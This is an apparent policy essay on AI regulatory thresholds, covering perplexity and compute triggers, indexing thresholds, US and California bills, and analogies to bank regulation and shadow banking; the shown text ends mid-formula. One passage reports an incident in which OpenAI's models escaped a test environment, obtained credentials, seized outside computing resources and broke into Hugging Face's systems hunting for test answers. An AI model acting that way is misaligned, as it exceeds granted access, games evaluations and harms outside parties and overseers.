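A model that gives every correct token a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better.

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed perplexity as a common measure of progress in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The paper argued that AI methods mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor, and it published OpenAI's figures although they help its competitors. Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. According to Constantin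 (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman then called for agreed limits on how far AI may exceed people, with safeguards before each step up.

These would be voluntary limits, but a legislature could use the same number as a trigger. Its advantage over compute is that it measures a result. If better methods let a developer get from 9 × 10^25 operations what once took 7 × 10^26, the compute total hides the improvement and the perplexity shows it. The measurement is also very cheap. For a 30-billion-parameter model and a test text of 10 million tokens, it takes

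2 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^7 = 6 × 10^17 FLOP

or about 60 cents' worth.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki concedes. Laboratories' perplexity figures are hard to compare, they are far removed from tests that officials could act on, they leave out progress after pre-training, and nobody knows how low perplexity can go. The figures are hard to compare partly because models split text into tokens of different lengths. Suppose one model's tokens average four characters and its perplexity is 8, while another's average five characters and its perplexity is 12. Dividing the base-2 logarithm of perplexity by token length gives 0.75 bits per character for the first and 0.72 for the second, so the second model predicts better despite its higher perplexity. Regulators could fix this by specifying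 the unit and the text used for measurement.

The more serious difficulty is that models keep improving after pre-training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's reply of 4 December, includes the company's own loss curve and lists three drawbacks of using loss. The first is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

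The second drawback is that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no cost. Larsen and colleagues point out that someone could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter "Z". Such a model would do badly on ordinary text. Suppose one token in 300 contains a z, and the model gives each of these a one-in-a-billion chance instead of one in seven. The average loss rises by

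(20.7 − 1.9) ÷ 300 ≈ 0.06

and perplexity by about 6%, though the model is hardly less useful. A developer in that position has avoided the trigger much more cheaply than one that gives up half its compute.

Kaplan's third objection is that limiting pre-training would lead companies to put more into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intended. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. Both companies have commercial interests in how a limit works, and Kaplan's case relies on Anthropic's own capability scores. But Epoch AI reported that o1 scored much higher than GPT-4o on difficult science questions, which also supports Kaplan's case.

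Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough estimate of how large that gap might be. Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their capability scores still rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If that applied to closed models, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap would at most halve the pace of progress. Progress could be faster than this estimate suggests, because developers under a real cap would try harder with the methods it left free. A trigger set at a fixed perplexity would likewise exempt stronger models each year.

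Kaplan would therefore also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues also treat perplexity as one component among several. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, would give at least as much attention to the share of development work that AI does and to whether monitoring is improving. All of these measures are closer to the hazard than perplexity, but they cost far more than 60 cents to take.

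### Testing to find out whether to test

A capability trigger is circular, because a developer has to test its model to learn whether the law requires testing. A careful company that finds a dangerous ability takes on heavy duties that a careless company with the same model would escape. Under EU law, the company at 9 × 10^24 FLOP with an unnoticed world-class model escapes them this way.

A two-stage rule avoids this circularity. A developer whose model meets an easily checked criterion, such as a compute threshold, must run a short test, and the result decides whether the heavier duties apply. Heim and Koessler's initial filter works this way, and *Beyond Training* also treats compute thresholds as useful for pre-screening but insufficient on their own. The EU applies a version of this rule to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider can submit benchmark results to rebut the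 presumption that its model belongs in the stricter tier, but its duties continue while the Commission considers them. The Commission does not accept promised safeguards as a reason to remove a model from the tier, so the decision depends on what the model can do.

The two stages multiply. If the first flags a share s₁ of the dangerous models and the test detects a share s₂ of those, the rule catches

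s₁ × s₂

of them. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, of which 10 are dangerous, and a $50,000 test detects 90% of the dangerous models it examines.

| First stage | Models tested | Dangerous models among them | Expected to be caught | Cost of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 20 | 4 | 3.6 | $1 million |
| Broad | 200 | 9 | 8.1 | $10 million |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a general problem. Even a perfect test would find only four dangerous models if the narrow trigger decided which models were tested. A threshold of 10^26 made some sense when crossing it brought the heavy duties directly, but it is too high for deciding which models to test. Legislators could lower it considerably if the test were short.

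The rules could also use more than one entry criterion. Compute and perplexity work well together because each tends to catch models that the other misses. If a developer saves compute through better methods, its model still has a low perplexity, and if it deliberately worsens its model's perplexity, it has still used the compute. Neither criterion would catch a strong open-weight model improved with a little reinforcement learning, so a third might be training on the parameters or outputs of a model that had already failed the test.

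When the rules cover more developers, the cost to small ones matters more. The state could pay for the first test, which at $10 million a year would cost little compared with training a single large model. For open-weight models, it can run the test without the developer's help, as AISI did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, although by then the weights are public. For closed models, the developer has to give access before release. A developer that refuses, or tests too weakly to produce a meaningful result, should face the heavier duties by default, so that it doesn't benefit from avoiding a proper test.

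## Updating and indexing thresholds

A two-stage rule still needs an entry criterion, and a fixed FLOP threshold becomes both too broad and too narrow over time. As training budgets grow, more models exceed it each year, including many that are far from the best, while better methods let developers build strong models that stay below it.

### Why the line could move either way

Suppose the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls threefold a year, which is close to the eight-month halving time that Ho and colleagues estimated. If the capability took 10^26 FLOP at first, then two years later it takes

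10^26 ÷ 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

A law with a compute threshold of 10^26 operations covers the first model to have the capability but misses a model that matches it two years later with a ninth of the compute.

The largest training runs keep growing. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, put the growth in training compute at four to five times a year over the past decade. If the largest run starts at 10^26, fourfold annual growth would bring it to 1.6 × 10^27 after two years. A company that could afford only an eighth of that compute could still train a model with 2 × 10^26, twice the threshold of 10^26.

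Legislators who wanted to keep covering the original danger would therefore have had to lower the threshold to 1.1 × 10^25, while those who wanted to cover only the very largest models would have had to raise it to about 1.6 × 10^27. These figures differ by a factor of 144 after just two years, so whether a threshold is out of date depends on its purpose.

### Forecasts to 2028

Kumar and Manning estimated how many publicly released models will pass various thresholds. They expected the total compute available for AI to grow about 4.1-fold a year and assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go to training released models. They then divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when about 90% went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

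| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, all models by the end of the year | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, all models by the end of the year | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP, all models by the end of the year | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new models that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

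The first three rows are running totals and the last is a yearly count. In the median projections, about 48 new models would pass 10^25 in 2028, compared with 22 in 2025. The number of models close to the largest training run would hardly change. If the EU's evaluation unit still had 36 staff in 2028, it could face more than one new model per person that year.

The forecasts have been fairly accurate so far. The method gives 23 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI had counted 24. This is a weak test, because Kumar and Manning set the size of that year's largest model to its actual value. In April 2025 there were about 30 models above 10^25 and two above 10^26. That October, the Carnegie Endowment reported only a few models above 10^26, which fits the lower part of the forecast range for 2025.

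A count for late 2026 would be more informative, but leading developers rarely publish their totals. McCandlish disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models were below 10^26, which is one reason to expect fewer models above that line than the median forecast. If developers increasingly release small models that learned from large ones, compute will no longer be divided among released models as it was in 2017–23. But the forecast also leaves out some models, because the underlying database includes only notable ones.

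These counts also cover models worldwide rather than companies with legal duties. For example, they include Chinese models that nobody offers in Europe, which add nothing to the Commission's work.

### Who may move the line

The European Commission can change the 10^25 figure without a new act of Parliament. Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires it to amend the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary EU law, when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block the change within three months, and either can extend that period by three more.

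The article mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as developments that might justify changing the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while better hardware is usually a reason to raise it, because more companies can then afford large runs. The Commission has so far left the threshold unchanged.

Only the California Legislature can change the thresholds in SB 53. The California Department of Technology sends it recommendations, with the first due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether the definition of a frontier model still applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which seems to call for raising the threshold as the largest training runs grow. Its recommendations must also align with any federal definition, as far as that is consistent with the law's purposes. The department accepted public comments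 until 1 June 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face and McCandlish's disclosure, but it can take both into account because it must assess recent evidence itself.

An earlier version of SB 53 had a quicker procedure, which allowed the attorney general to adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a bill analysis from that September, legislators replaced this power with the yearly recommendations to meet opponents' concerns. They also raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million. An earlier analysis by the California Assembly explains that a committee had added the $100 million test to avoid overburdening start-ups.

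The vetoed SB 1047 would have delegated more. Under the text in AGORA, a state agency would have set the compute thresholds by regulation from 2027, and the original numbers would have stayed in force until it did. That fallback is useful because, if the agency had been slow to act, an old threshold would have applied instead of none. A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, would also let a commission adjust a 10^26 threshold by regulation.

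Opponents of delegation have a reasonable worry, since a company could acquire heavy duties without any elected body having voted for them. But the legislative route is slow. A California bill introduced in December 2026 and signed the following autumn would normally take effect in January 2028, about 13 months after its introduction. If the compute needed for a capability falls threefold a year, it falls in that time by a factor of

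3^(13/12) ≈ 3.3

### From $50 billion to $250 billion

Congress left a size threshold in American bank law unchanged for eight years, then raised it fivefold. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required stricter standards for banks with at least $50 billion in assets, including liquidity rules and regular stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in a severe recession. Congress did not index the figure. Regional banks complained that it treated them like Wall Street firms, and in 2018 Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion. The Federal Reserve could still apply stricter standards to banks above $100 billion, but in 2019 it relaxed many of those standards.

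Inflation explains little of the threshold's increase from $50 billion to $250 billion. Consumer prices rose about 15% between 2010 and 2018, so indexing to inflation would have raised the threshold to about $58 billion. Indexing to the size of the American economy would have raised it to about $69 billion. The rest of the increase came from a decision that banks with between roughly $70 billion and $250 billion in assets needed less supervision.

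Silicon Valley Bank was in that range. Its parent company grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next morning. Although Congress had treated banks of this size as less of a threat to the system, the government guaranteed all the bank's deposits, including those above the normal insurance limit, because it feared that the run would spread.

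The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, led by Vice Chair Michael Barr, blamed first the bank's managers and then supervisors, who had been slow to see problems and even slower to insist that the bank fix them. It also found that looser rules and a shift towards less assertive supervision had made supervisors less effective. Under the earlier liquidity rule, the company would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022 and about 17% short in February 2023.

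Under the old threshold, supervisors would have seen a shortfall several months earlier, but it is far from certain that the bank would have survived. No ordinary liquidity rule provides for the loss of a quarter of deposits in a day. The Federal Reserve's severe scenarios in those years also assumed falling interest rates, whereas the bank's losses came from rising ones.

Even under the new rules, requirements lagged behind a bank's growth. Regulators measured size by a four-quarter average and then gave banks time to prepare, so Silicon Valley Bank would have faced its first Federal Reserve stress test in 2024, the year after it failed. Averaging stops a bank from avoiding a threshold by shrinking for a single reporting date, but it also gives a fast-growing bank years of lighter treatment. California's revenue test for AI developers uses the preceding calendar year, which creates a similar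 but milder delay.

### Banks just below the line

Banks also adjusted their size to the thresholds. New York Community Bancorp kept its average assets just under $50 billion for several years, partly by selling loans, and grew past that figure in 2018, when Congress raised the threshold. In *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (2023), the economists Alvero, Ando and Xiao found more banks just below the Dodd-Frank thresholds than a smooth distribution of sizes would contain. They used the excess to estimate what the rules cost, because the profitable growth a bank gives up to avoid a rule shows roughly how much it would pay to stay exempt.

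By this measure, the costs were substantial but well below what banks had reported. Legislators should probably discount AI companies' cost estimates similarly. The method would also work for AI if regulators published developers' compute totals or research budgets.

Companies are likely to bunch just below a threshold wherever crossing it brings a large cost. Some measures are easier for them to adjust than others. A lab that shrinks a training run to stay below a compute threshold gives up capability, but it might get below a research-spending threshold by describing some of its engineers' work as product development. Duties that increase in several small steps would give companies less reason to stop just below any one of them.

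### Four ways to keep a threshold current

Legislators can tie a threshold to a formula, make it expire on a set date or let experts revise it. The table shows where each method would put a threshold of 10^26 FLOP after two years if the largest training run starts at 10^27 FLOP and grows fourfold a year.

| Method | Threshold after two years | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Index to consumer prices | 10^26, since FLOP have no price | Useful only for dollar amounts |
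| A tenth of the largest run | 1.6 × 10^27 | Exempts models that are as dangerous as ones it used to cover |
| Sunset date | None, unless legislators renew it | A deadlock ends the rule |
| Expert revision | Whatever the experts decide | Slow, and open to political pressure |

Financial regulators usually update thresholds by indexing them to inflation. In November 2025 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, raised the size at which banks need audited accounts from $500 million to $1 billion and provided for regular adjustments in line with consumer prices. The old figure dated from 1993, and prices had slightly more than doubled since, so the increase mostly offset past inflation. Regular small adjustments also give lobbyists fewer opportunities to seek large increases, such as a fivefold one.

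Indexing to inflation would help much less in AI, where budgets and hardware change far faster than consumer prices. At 3% inflation, a $500 million revenue threshold would rise to about $530 million after two years, while a successful lab's revenue may have grown tenfold. SB 1047 would have adjusted its $100 million training-cost threshold for inflation each year, but falling compute prices would probably have changed the threshold's effect far more.

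A threshold set relative to the largest training run keeps the number of covered models steady, so a small regulator can plan its work. Kumar and Manning suggest that a regulator could reset the threshold every quarter to cover any model at least a tenth as large as the largest one at the start of that quarter. A developer would then know the current threshold, but not what it will be when a six-month training run ends.

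The regulator would also need reliable compute totals. The Commission could calculate such a threshold because it receives figures from providers above 10^25. California could not, because SB 53 does not require developers to report their totals. A single company could also raise the threshold. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the largest run, which is 10^27. If one lab then trains a model at 3 × 10^27, the threshold rises from 10^26 to 3 × 10^26. That would exempt new models at 2 × 10^26, including the lab's own, though they would be no less dangerous than before.

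An index could instead follow efficiency, lowering the threshold by two thirds a year so that it keeps matching the same level of capability. But the right rate is hard to choose. The two ends of the interval around Ho and colleagues' estimate imply thresholds that differ by a factor of about eight after two years, so a formula written into a statute could be badly wrong.

Sunset dates force legislators to revisit a threshold, but if the whole trigger lapses when they do nothing, companies that dislike the rule can escape it by delaying renewal. It would be better to put the expiry date on the exemption for models below the threshold. The law could provide that a threshold of 10^26 operations drops to 3 × 10^25 after two years unless the regulator publishes evidence that models in between are safe to leave out. The companies that know the most about those models would then have a reason to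 share that information with the regulator.

Experts revising a threshold can consider things that no formula includes, such as a new training method that makes small models much better at hacking. But regulators may not use the power to revise well. The Federal Reserve had discretion over the rules for banks of Silicon Valley Bank's size and used it mainly to relax them. A sensible compromise for AI would be a default formula that a regulator could override in either direction, with published reasons and within limits set by the legislature.

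### The dispute over 10^25

By late 2026, the main American argument was whether to lower the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a federal framework that would cover developers of models above 10^25 only if they also earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The revenue figure would rise with inflation, and an agency would review the criteria at least annually. Anthropic also suggested that lawmakers might later need a threshold based on capabilities, since the compute needed for dangerous models may fall.

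A draft federal bill that leaked in October used the same 10^25 threshold and had two tiers, with a $500 million revenue test (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*). Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft translated the company's framework into legislative language (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Some safety advocates thought the bill too weak, arguing that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised changes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

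David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, thought the draft covered too much and wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he added that the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOPs is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 for leading models. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argued that large labs could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones.

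A week later, California legislators introduced AB 1. Mowshowitz notes that it would lower the state's threshold to 10^25. Some duties would apply to every developer above that threshold. The heaviest, including hosting evaluators placed in the company by the state, would apply only to those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). This spending test would replace SB 53's revenue test for large developers.

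Four invented companies show how much the choice of test matters.

| Company | SB 53 | AB 1 | Anthropic's June framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up: model at 2 × 10^25, $20 million revenue, $60 million research | Exempt | Basic duties | Exempt |
| Lab with no sales: model at 9 × 10^25, $1.2 billion research | Exempt | All duties | All duties |
| Growing lab: model at 2 × 10^26, $200 million revenue, $400 million research | Basic duties | All duties | Exempt |
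| Retailer: model at 1.1 × 10^26, $80 billion revenue, none of it from AI, $80 million research | All duties | Basic duties | Exempt |

Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, describes AB 1 as extending the state's rules to more companies. That is right overall, but the retailer would move down to the basic duties. A spending test also applies sooner than a revenue test to a company that invests long before it earns. Z.AI reported about 2.2 billion yuan, or roughly $300 million, of research spending in 2024. If most of that counts as frontier research and California can apply its law to a Chinese company, Z.AI would be a large developer as soon as it trained a model above 10^25. Under a revenue test, it might not become one until 2029.

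Sacks's objection is weak against the June framework, which exempts any company that meets neither the revenue test nor the spending test. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* likewise concludes that the framework's combined threshold covers only a small number of companies. The objection is stronger against the leaked draft and AB 1, because their lower tiers have no size test. At $1 per 10^18 operations, a run of 10^25 costs $10 million. A well-funded start-up can afford that, and more start-ups will be able to as prices fall.

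The draft's wording could widen its reach further. In Rijo's summary, the draft counts later fine-tuning towards a model's total compute and covers anyone who has trained a model that passes the threshold. Under SB 53, a frontier developer must have used enough compute itself to pass the threshold. Without that condition, a start-up that fine-tuned a large open-weight model for a few thousand dollars might become a frontier developer, and "most of Silicon Valley" would be less of an exaggeration. Legislators could prevent this by keeping SB 53's condition.

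The comparison with 10^27 is less persuasive, because differences in FLOP are a poor measure of differences in capability. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a training run of 10^25 FLOP in late 2026 is equivalent to one of 9 × 10^25 in late 2024. That is more than twice the training compute of GPT-4o, the largest model of 2024 in Kumar and Manning's data. Sacks is describing a threshold for the largest models, while AB 1's supporters want one for models that could do serious harm.

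AB 1 addresses both concerns fairly well, as long as its basic duties stay cheap. Incident reporting should be cheap, but the bill also requires developers to assess models for catastrophic risk before using or releasing them. A short test costing $50,000 would add 0.5% to the cost of a $10 million training run, but a $1 million assessment would add 10%, in which case Sacks would have a point. A two-stage rule for small developers would avoid most of that cost.

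The spending test will also become outdated. Compute for AI is growing severalfold each year, so a $100 million research budget will probably become ordinary for companies well behind the frontier, and indexing the threshold to inflation would barely help. A companion bill, SB 27, shows that some California legislators are now willing to delegate such decisions. It would limit how much compute developers devote to AI research and how fast capabilities advance, and Mowshowitz reports that the government would decide how those limits change. If AB 1 instead keeps SB 53's arrangement, in which officials recommend changes and the Legislature decides, the bill's 10^25 threshold could already be out of date when it takes effect.

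## Where the comparison with shadow banking fails

The claim that AI thresholds will create another shadow banking system rests on five premises:

1. The rule imposes a significant cost on the firms it covers.
2. A close substitute for the covered activity lies outside the rule.
3. Firms move to the substitute because of that cost.
4. The substitute carries about the same risk.
5. The risk returns to the public that the rule is there to protect.

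Good evidence supports all five premises for bank conduits. For AI, close substitutes clearly exist for some purposes, since a distilled model can do much of what the original model does. The other premises are weaker for AI, or hold for reasons that have little to do with banking.

### What supervision costs and what it buys

Full capital requirements would have cost a bank about four times what it earned from a conduit. Few AI rules are that expensive for a large developer. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that complying with the EU AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models, or add up to 17% to development costs. For a $100 million training run, €400,000 is around half a percent of the cost, and 17% is $17 million. State laws that mainly require developers to publish information probably cost closer to the lower figure.

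A law that let officials hold back a release could cost far more. Suppose a new model would raise a lab's yearly revenue of $10 billion by a fifth. A three-month delay would then cost

$10 billion × 0.2 × 0.25 = $500 million

A developer might accept a somewhat weaker model to avoid that. The cost premise is therefore weak under current law but would be much stronger under the bills before Congress.

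Banks also get deposit insurance and emergency loans in return for supervision. In September 2008 Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, two investment banks whose lenders were losing confidence in them, moved into the regulatory perimeter by becoming bank holding companies. They accepted closer supervision by the Federal Reserve in exchange for lasting access to its support.

AI developers have no reason to want to be regulated that compares with the support banks receive. Signing the EU's Code of Practice reduces paperwork, but only for companies that already have duties under the AI Act. An AI developer should therefore be more likely than a bank to move outside the rules under the same burden, and an AI regulator has no valuable support to withdraw from a company that does.

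AI rules are not unfair just because AI developers lack the public support that banks receive. Capital requirements are partly a condition of that support, whereas the case for AI safety rules rests on possible harm to outsiders. Pollution law has the same basis, and it applies to factories even though the state does not insure their debts.

### A measure that weakens without any avoidance

Developers cut compute to save money, as Dean Ball argued, so a model that falls below a compute threshold is poor evidence that its developer was trying to avoid the rule. The comparison with banks also fails because the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, and would do so even if no developer knew about the threshold. By contrast, a bank needed about the same cushion against losses on a $100 loan to a given company in 2007 as in 1988.

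The compute needed for a given level of capability falls each year, but nobody knows the rate precisely. Barnett cites estimates ranging from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 per year. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 after about 25 months at the slowest rate, or about 7 months at the fastest.

Companies can also reduce their burden by getting a rule narrowed, without moving any activity outside it. SB 53 had already passed an Assembly committee by 10 votes to 0 when its supporters narrowed it to meet opponents' concerns. Besides raising the revenue test, they dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030 and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, according to a California Assembly analysis. Mission Local reports that a year earlier, eight of California's members of Congress had written to Governor Newsom about SB 1047, calling its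 underlying concerns "hypothetical".

This has often happened in finance too, as with the exemption for conduit assets in 2004 and the higher size threshold for banks in 2018. Someone who looks only for firms that restructure to escape a rule would miss it. A company can abandon a voluntary commitment without lobbying. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies, has warned that many leading developers are quietly retreating from their safety commitments, KQED reports.

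### A loan has one owner, but a model can have thousands

When a bank sells a loan, the loan moves to the buyer. The risk may be hard to find after the sale, but the sale does not duplicate it. But a developer that gives another company a copy of its model's weights still has the original, and both companies can run the model.

Copying is also very cheap. Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models at about one terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. Over an ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second, a copy takes

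8 × 10^12 ÷ 10^9 = 8,000 seconds

or a little over two hours. Training a frontier model may take tens of thousands of chips, but a single cluster with a few chips can run it. A rule that controls large training runs therefore does little about a dangerous model that already exists.

Shadow banking could shrink quickly. Conduits dwindled within months once investors stopped buying their commercial paper, and new accounting rules later put other vehicles' assets back on bank balance sheets. Even regulators who had acted far too late could still bring some of the activity back under bank regulation.

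Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and judges how easily they could reverse each one. Governments could reverse successful tampering with hardware monitors, but it would be almost impossible to reverse the development or release of a catastrophically dangerous model. Even if a developer deleted every copy, it could not prove to a rival country that it had done so.

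This difference matters most for open-weight and stolen models, because the developer of a closed model can still switch it off. Bank regulators more or less waited for the problem to grow and then extended the regulatory perimeter, but an AI regulator cannot do that with models that many people can download and run.

An AI substitute is also less certain to be as risky as the original. A conduit held the same loans that the bank would have held, so the loans carried the same risk. A distilled model may be less dangerous than its teacher because it is less capable, or more dangerous because it lacks the teacher's safeguards, so its risk has to be tested.

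### Harm without a run

Banks are fragile because they owe money on demand and cannot sell their loans quickly at full value. Take the bank with $100 of loans, $92 of deposits and $8 of capital, and suppose it can sell loans in a hurry for only 85 cents on the dollar. If depositors withdraw half their money, or $46, the bank has to sell loans with a face value of

$46 ÷ 0.85 ≈ $54.12

The bank now has $45.88 of loans against $46 of deposits, so it is insolvent, though every borrower would have repaid in full. Depositors who foresee this have good reason to withdraw first, so the fear that a bank will fail can make it fail. Forced sales also lower the value of similar loans at other banks.

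Banks are vulnerable to runs because they have short-term debts, thin capital and assets that lose value in a hurried sale. Public support can stop a run, because depositors who trust a guarantee have no reason to rush to withdraw their money.

OpenAI's July incident affected Hugging Face even though Hugging Face had not lent OpenAI money or guaranteed its models. According to a California Assembly committee's account, OpenAI's models found a previously unknown flaw in the software connecting their test environment to the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold answers to the test, obtained credentials, took over outside computing resources and got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. KQED reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. In its November summary, the Governor of California's office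 referred to dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited flaws on outside platforms.

The idea that risk "returns" to the public fits AI badly. Conduit losses reached taxpayers through guarantees that banks had written and some could not honour. An AI model can harm strangers directly, whether or not any rule covers its developer and whether or not anyone bails the developer out.

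Size is a poorer guide to danger in AI than in banking. A small bank can usually fail without much harm to the wider system, so it makes sense to supervise it lightly. But a small company with a copy of a very capable model could do as much damage in a single attack as a large company could.

If thousands of companies use the same AI model, one flaw can affect them all at once. Unlike a run on shadow banks, the flaw does not get worse because people fear it, and a government cannot fix it by announcing a guarantee.

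### Do the leaders' better models protect everyone else?

A different challenge to the comparison accepts that capability spreads below the line but holds that this matters less than it seems. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe a model's performance p as a function of the money i invested in its training compute:

p = f(i)

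Cheaper chips and better methods have two effects. The first, the access effect, is that a given level of performance costs less to reach. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The second, the performance effect, is that a given budget buys a better model.

The access effect helps smaller developers, but the performance effect helps the largest investors at the same time. Pilz and colleagues imagine a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual waiting for a new capability. The large investor reaches it first, then the company, and eventually the individual, by which time the large investor has a much better model.

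If a capability is dangerous, the largest investors in compute will probably discover it first. They can warn the government and use their stronger models for defence, for example to find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing large compute users can address the most severe risks, at least for a time. With those defences in place, a model that escapes the rules would do less harm, just as a loan does less harm when somebody has already covered its losses.

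The argument works only if the defence is ready before the capability spreads. By Barnett's estimates, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute catches up with the leader's current model in about 7 to 25 months, even if its budget never grows. That may be long enough for a well-run bank to fix its software, but perhaps not for a hospital with old equipment, and it is probably too short to develop and distribute a new vaccine. Distillation, theft or the release of weights could shorten the delay.

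A better model does not always help the defender either. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that even a very good protein model might not yield a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. They also note that some dangerous capabilities may first appear in small, specialised models. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a millionth of California's threshold.

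The lead gained by spending more on compute may not last. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, a working paper by Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson, compares a model whose training budget stays at $1,000 with one whose budget starts there and grows 3.6-fold a year. The model with the growing budget at first gets better at predicting text than the other, but the gap later shrinks because each further increase in compute brings a smaller improvement (summarised in a brief by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2026).

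A simple version of the calculation shows why. Suppose hardware doubles in value for money every two years and algorithms double in efficiency every eight months. Together, these make a fixed budget go four times as far each year. The leader's effective compute grows 4 × 3.6 = 14.4 times a year. If avoidable loss falls with compute raised to the power 0.15, an illustrative figure, then after t years the gap, as a share of the starting avoidable loss, is

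4^(−0.15t) − 14.4^(−0.15t)

It is 14% after one year, 23% after three and 11% after ten.

The result from Gundlach and colleagues does not directly forecast danger, because a small gap in loss can accompany a large gap in capability. GPT-4o and o1, for example, had nearly the same loss but quite different abilities. Gundlach and colleagues also recognise that small differences can matter greatly when models compete against each other, as an attacker's and a defender's might. Even so, their result undermines the assumption that whoever spends the most will always stay far ahead.

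How much the leaders' advantage matters therefore depends on the kind of hazard. Some harms depend on the gap between attacker and defender, so a stronger defensive model can keep the attacker out. Others depend on the absolute capability of the attacker's model. If a model can guide an unskilled person through making a dangerous pathogen, it remains just as useful for that purpose after a better model appears, even if it falls below the regulatory threshold. In such cases, the best models provide warning but not necessarily protection.

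Pilz and colleagues' argument is also about the largest investors, not the largest training runs, so a regulator who relied on it would need information about the leading companies' models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations as well.

### How would anyone know that a rule caused the move?

Bank regulators and economists have much better records than their counterparts in AI. Every loan a bank records is also a debt that somebody else owes, so an auditor can check one record against another. Dollar amounts can also be added across firms. Audited accounts did not prevent the conduit boom, but Acharya and colleagues later used them with market data to identify the sponsors and show which banks had used conduits most.

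AI capability has no agreed unit of measurement, and no other party keeps a matching record to check it against. SB 53 relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and gives public bodies some means to verify those disclosures. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues argue that California still has to strengthen the evaluation and assessment system this approach needs. The state is only now setting up its register of AI auditors and standards for their independence. Compute is easier to audit than capability because cloud bills provide matching records, but regulators seldom collect them.

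Bunching would be one sign of a response to the rules. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) defines a firm as complying at the boundary when

0 ≤ θ − r ≤ ε

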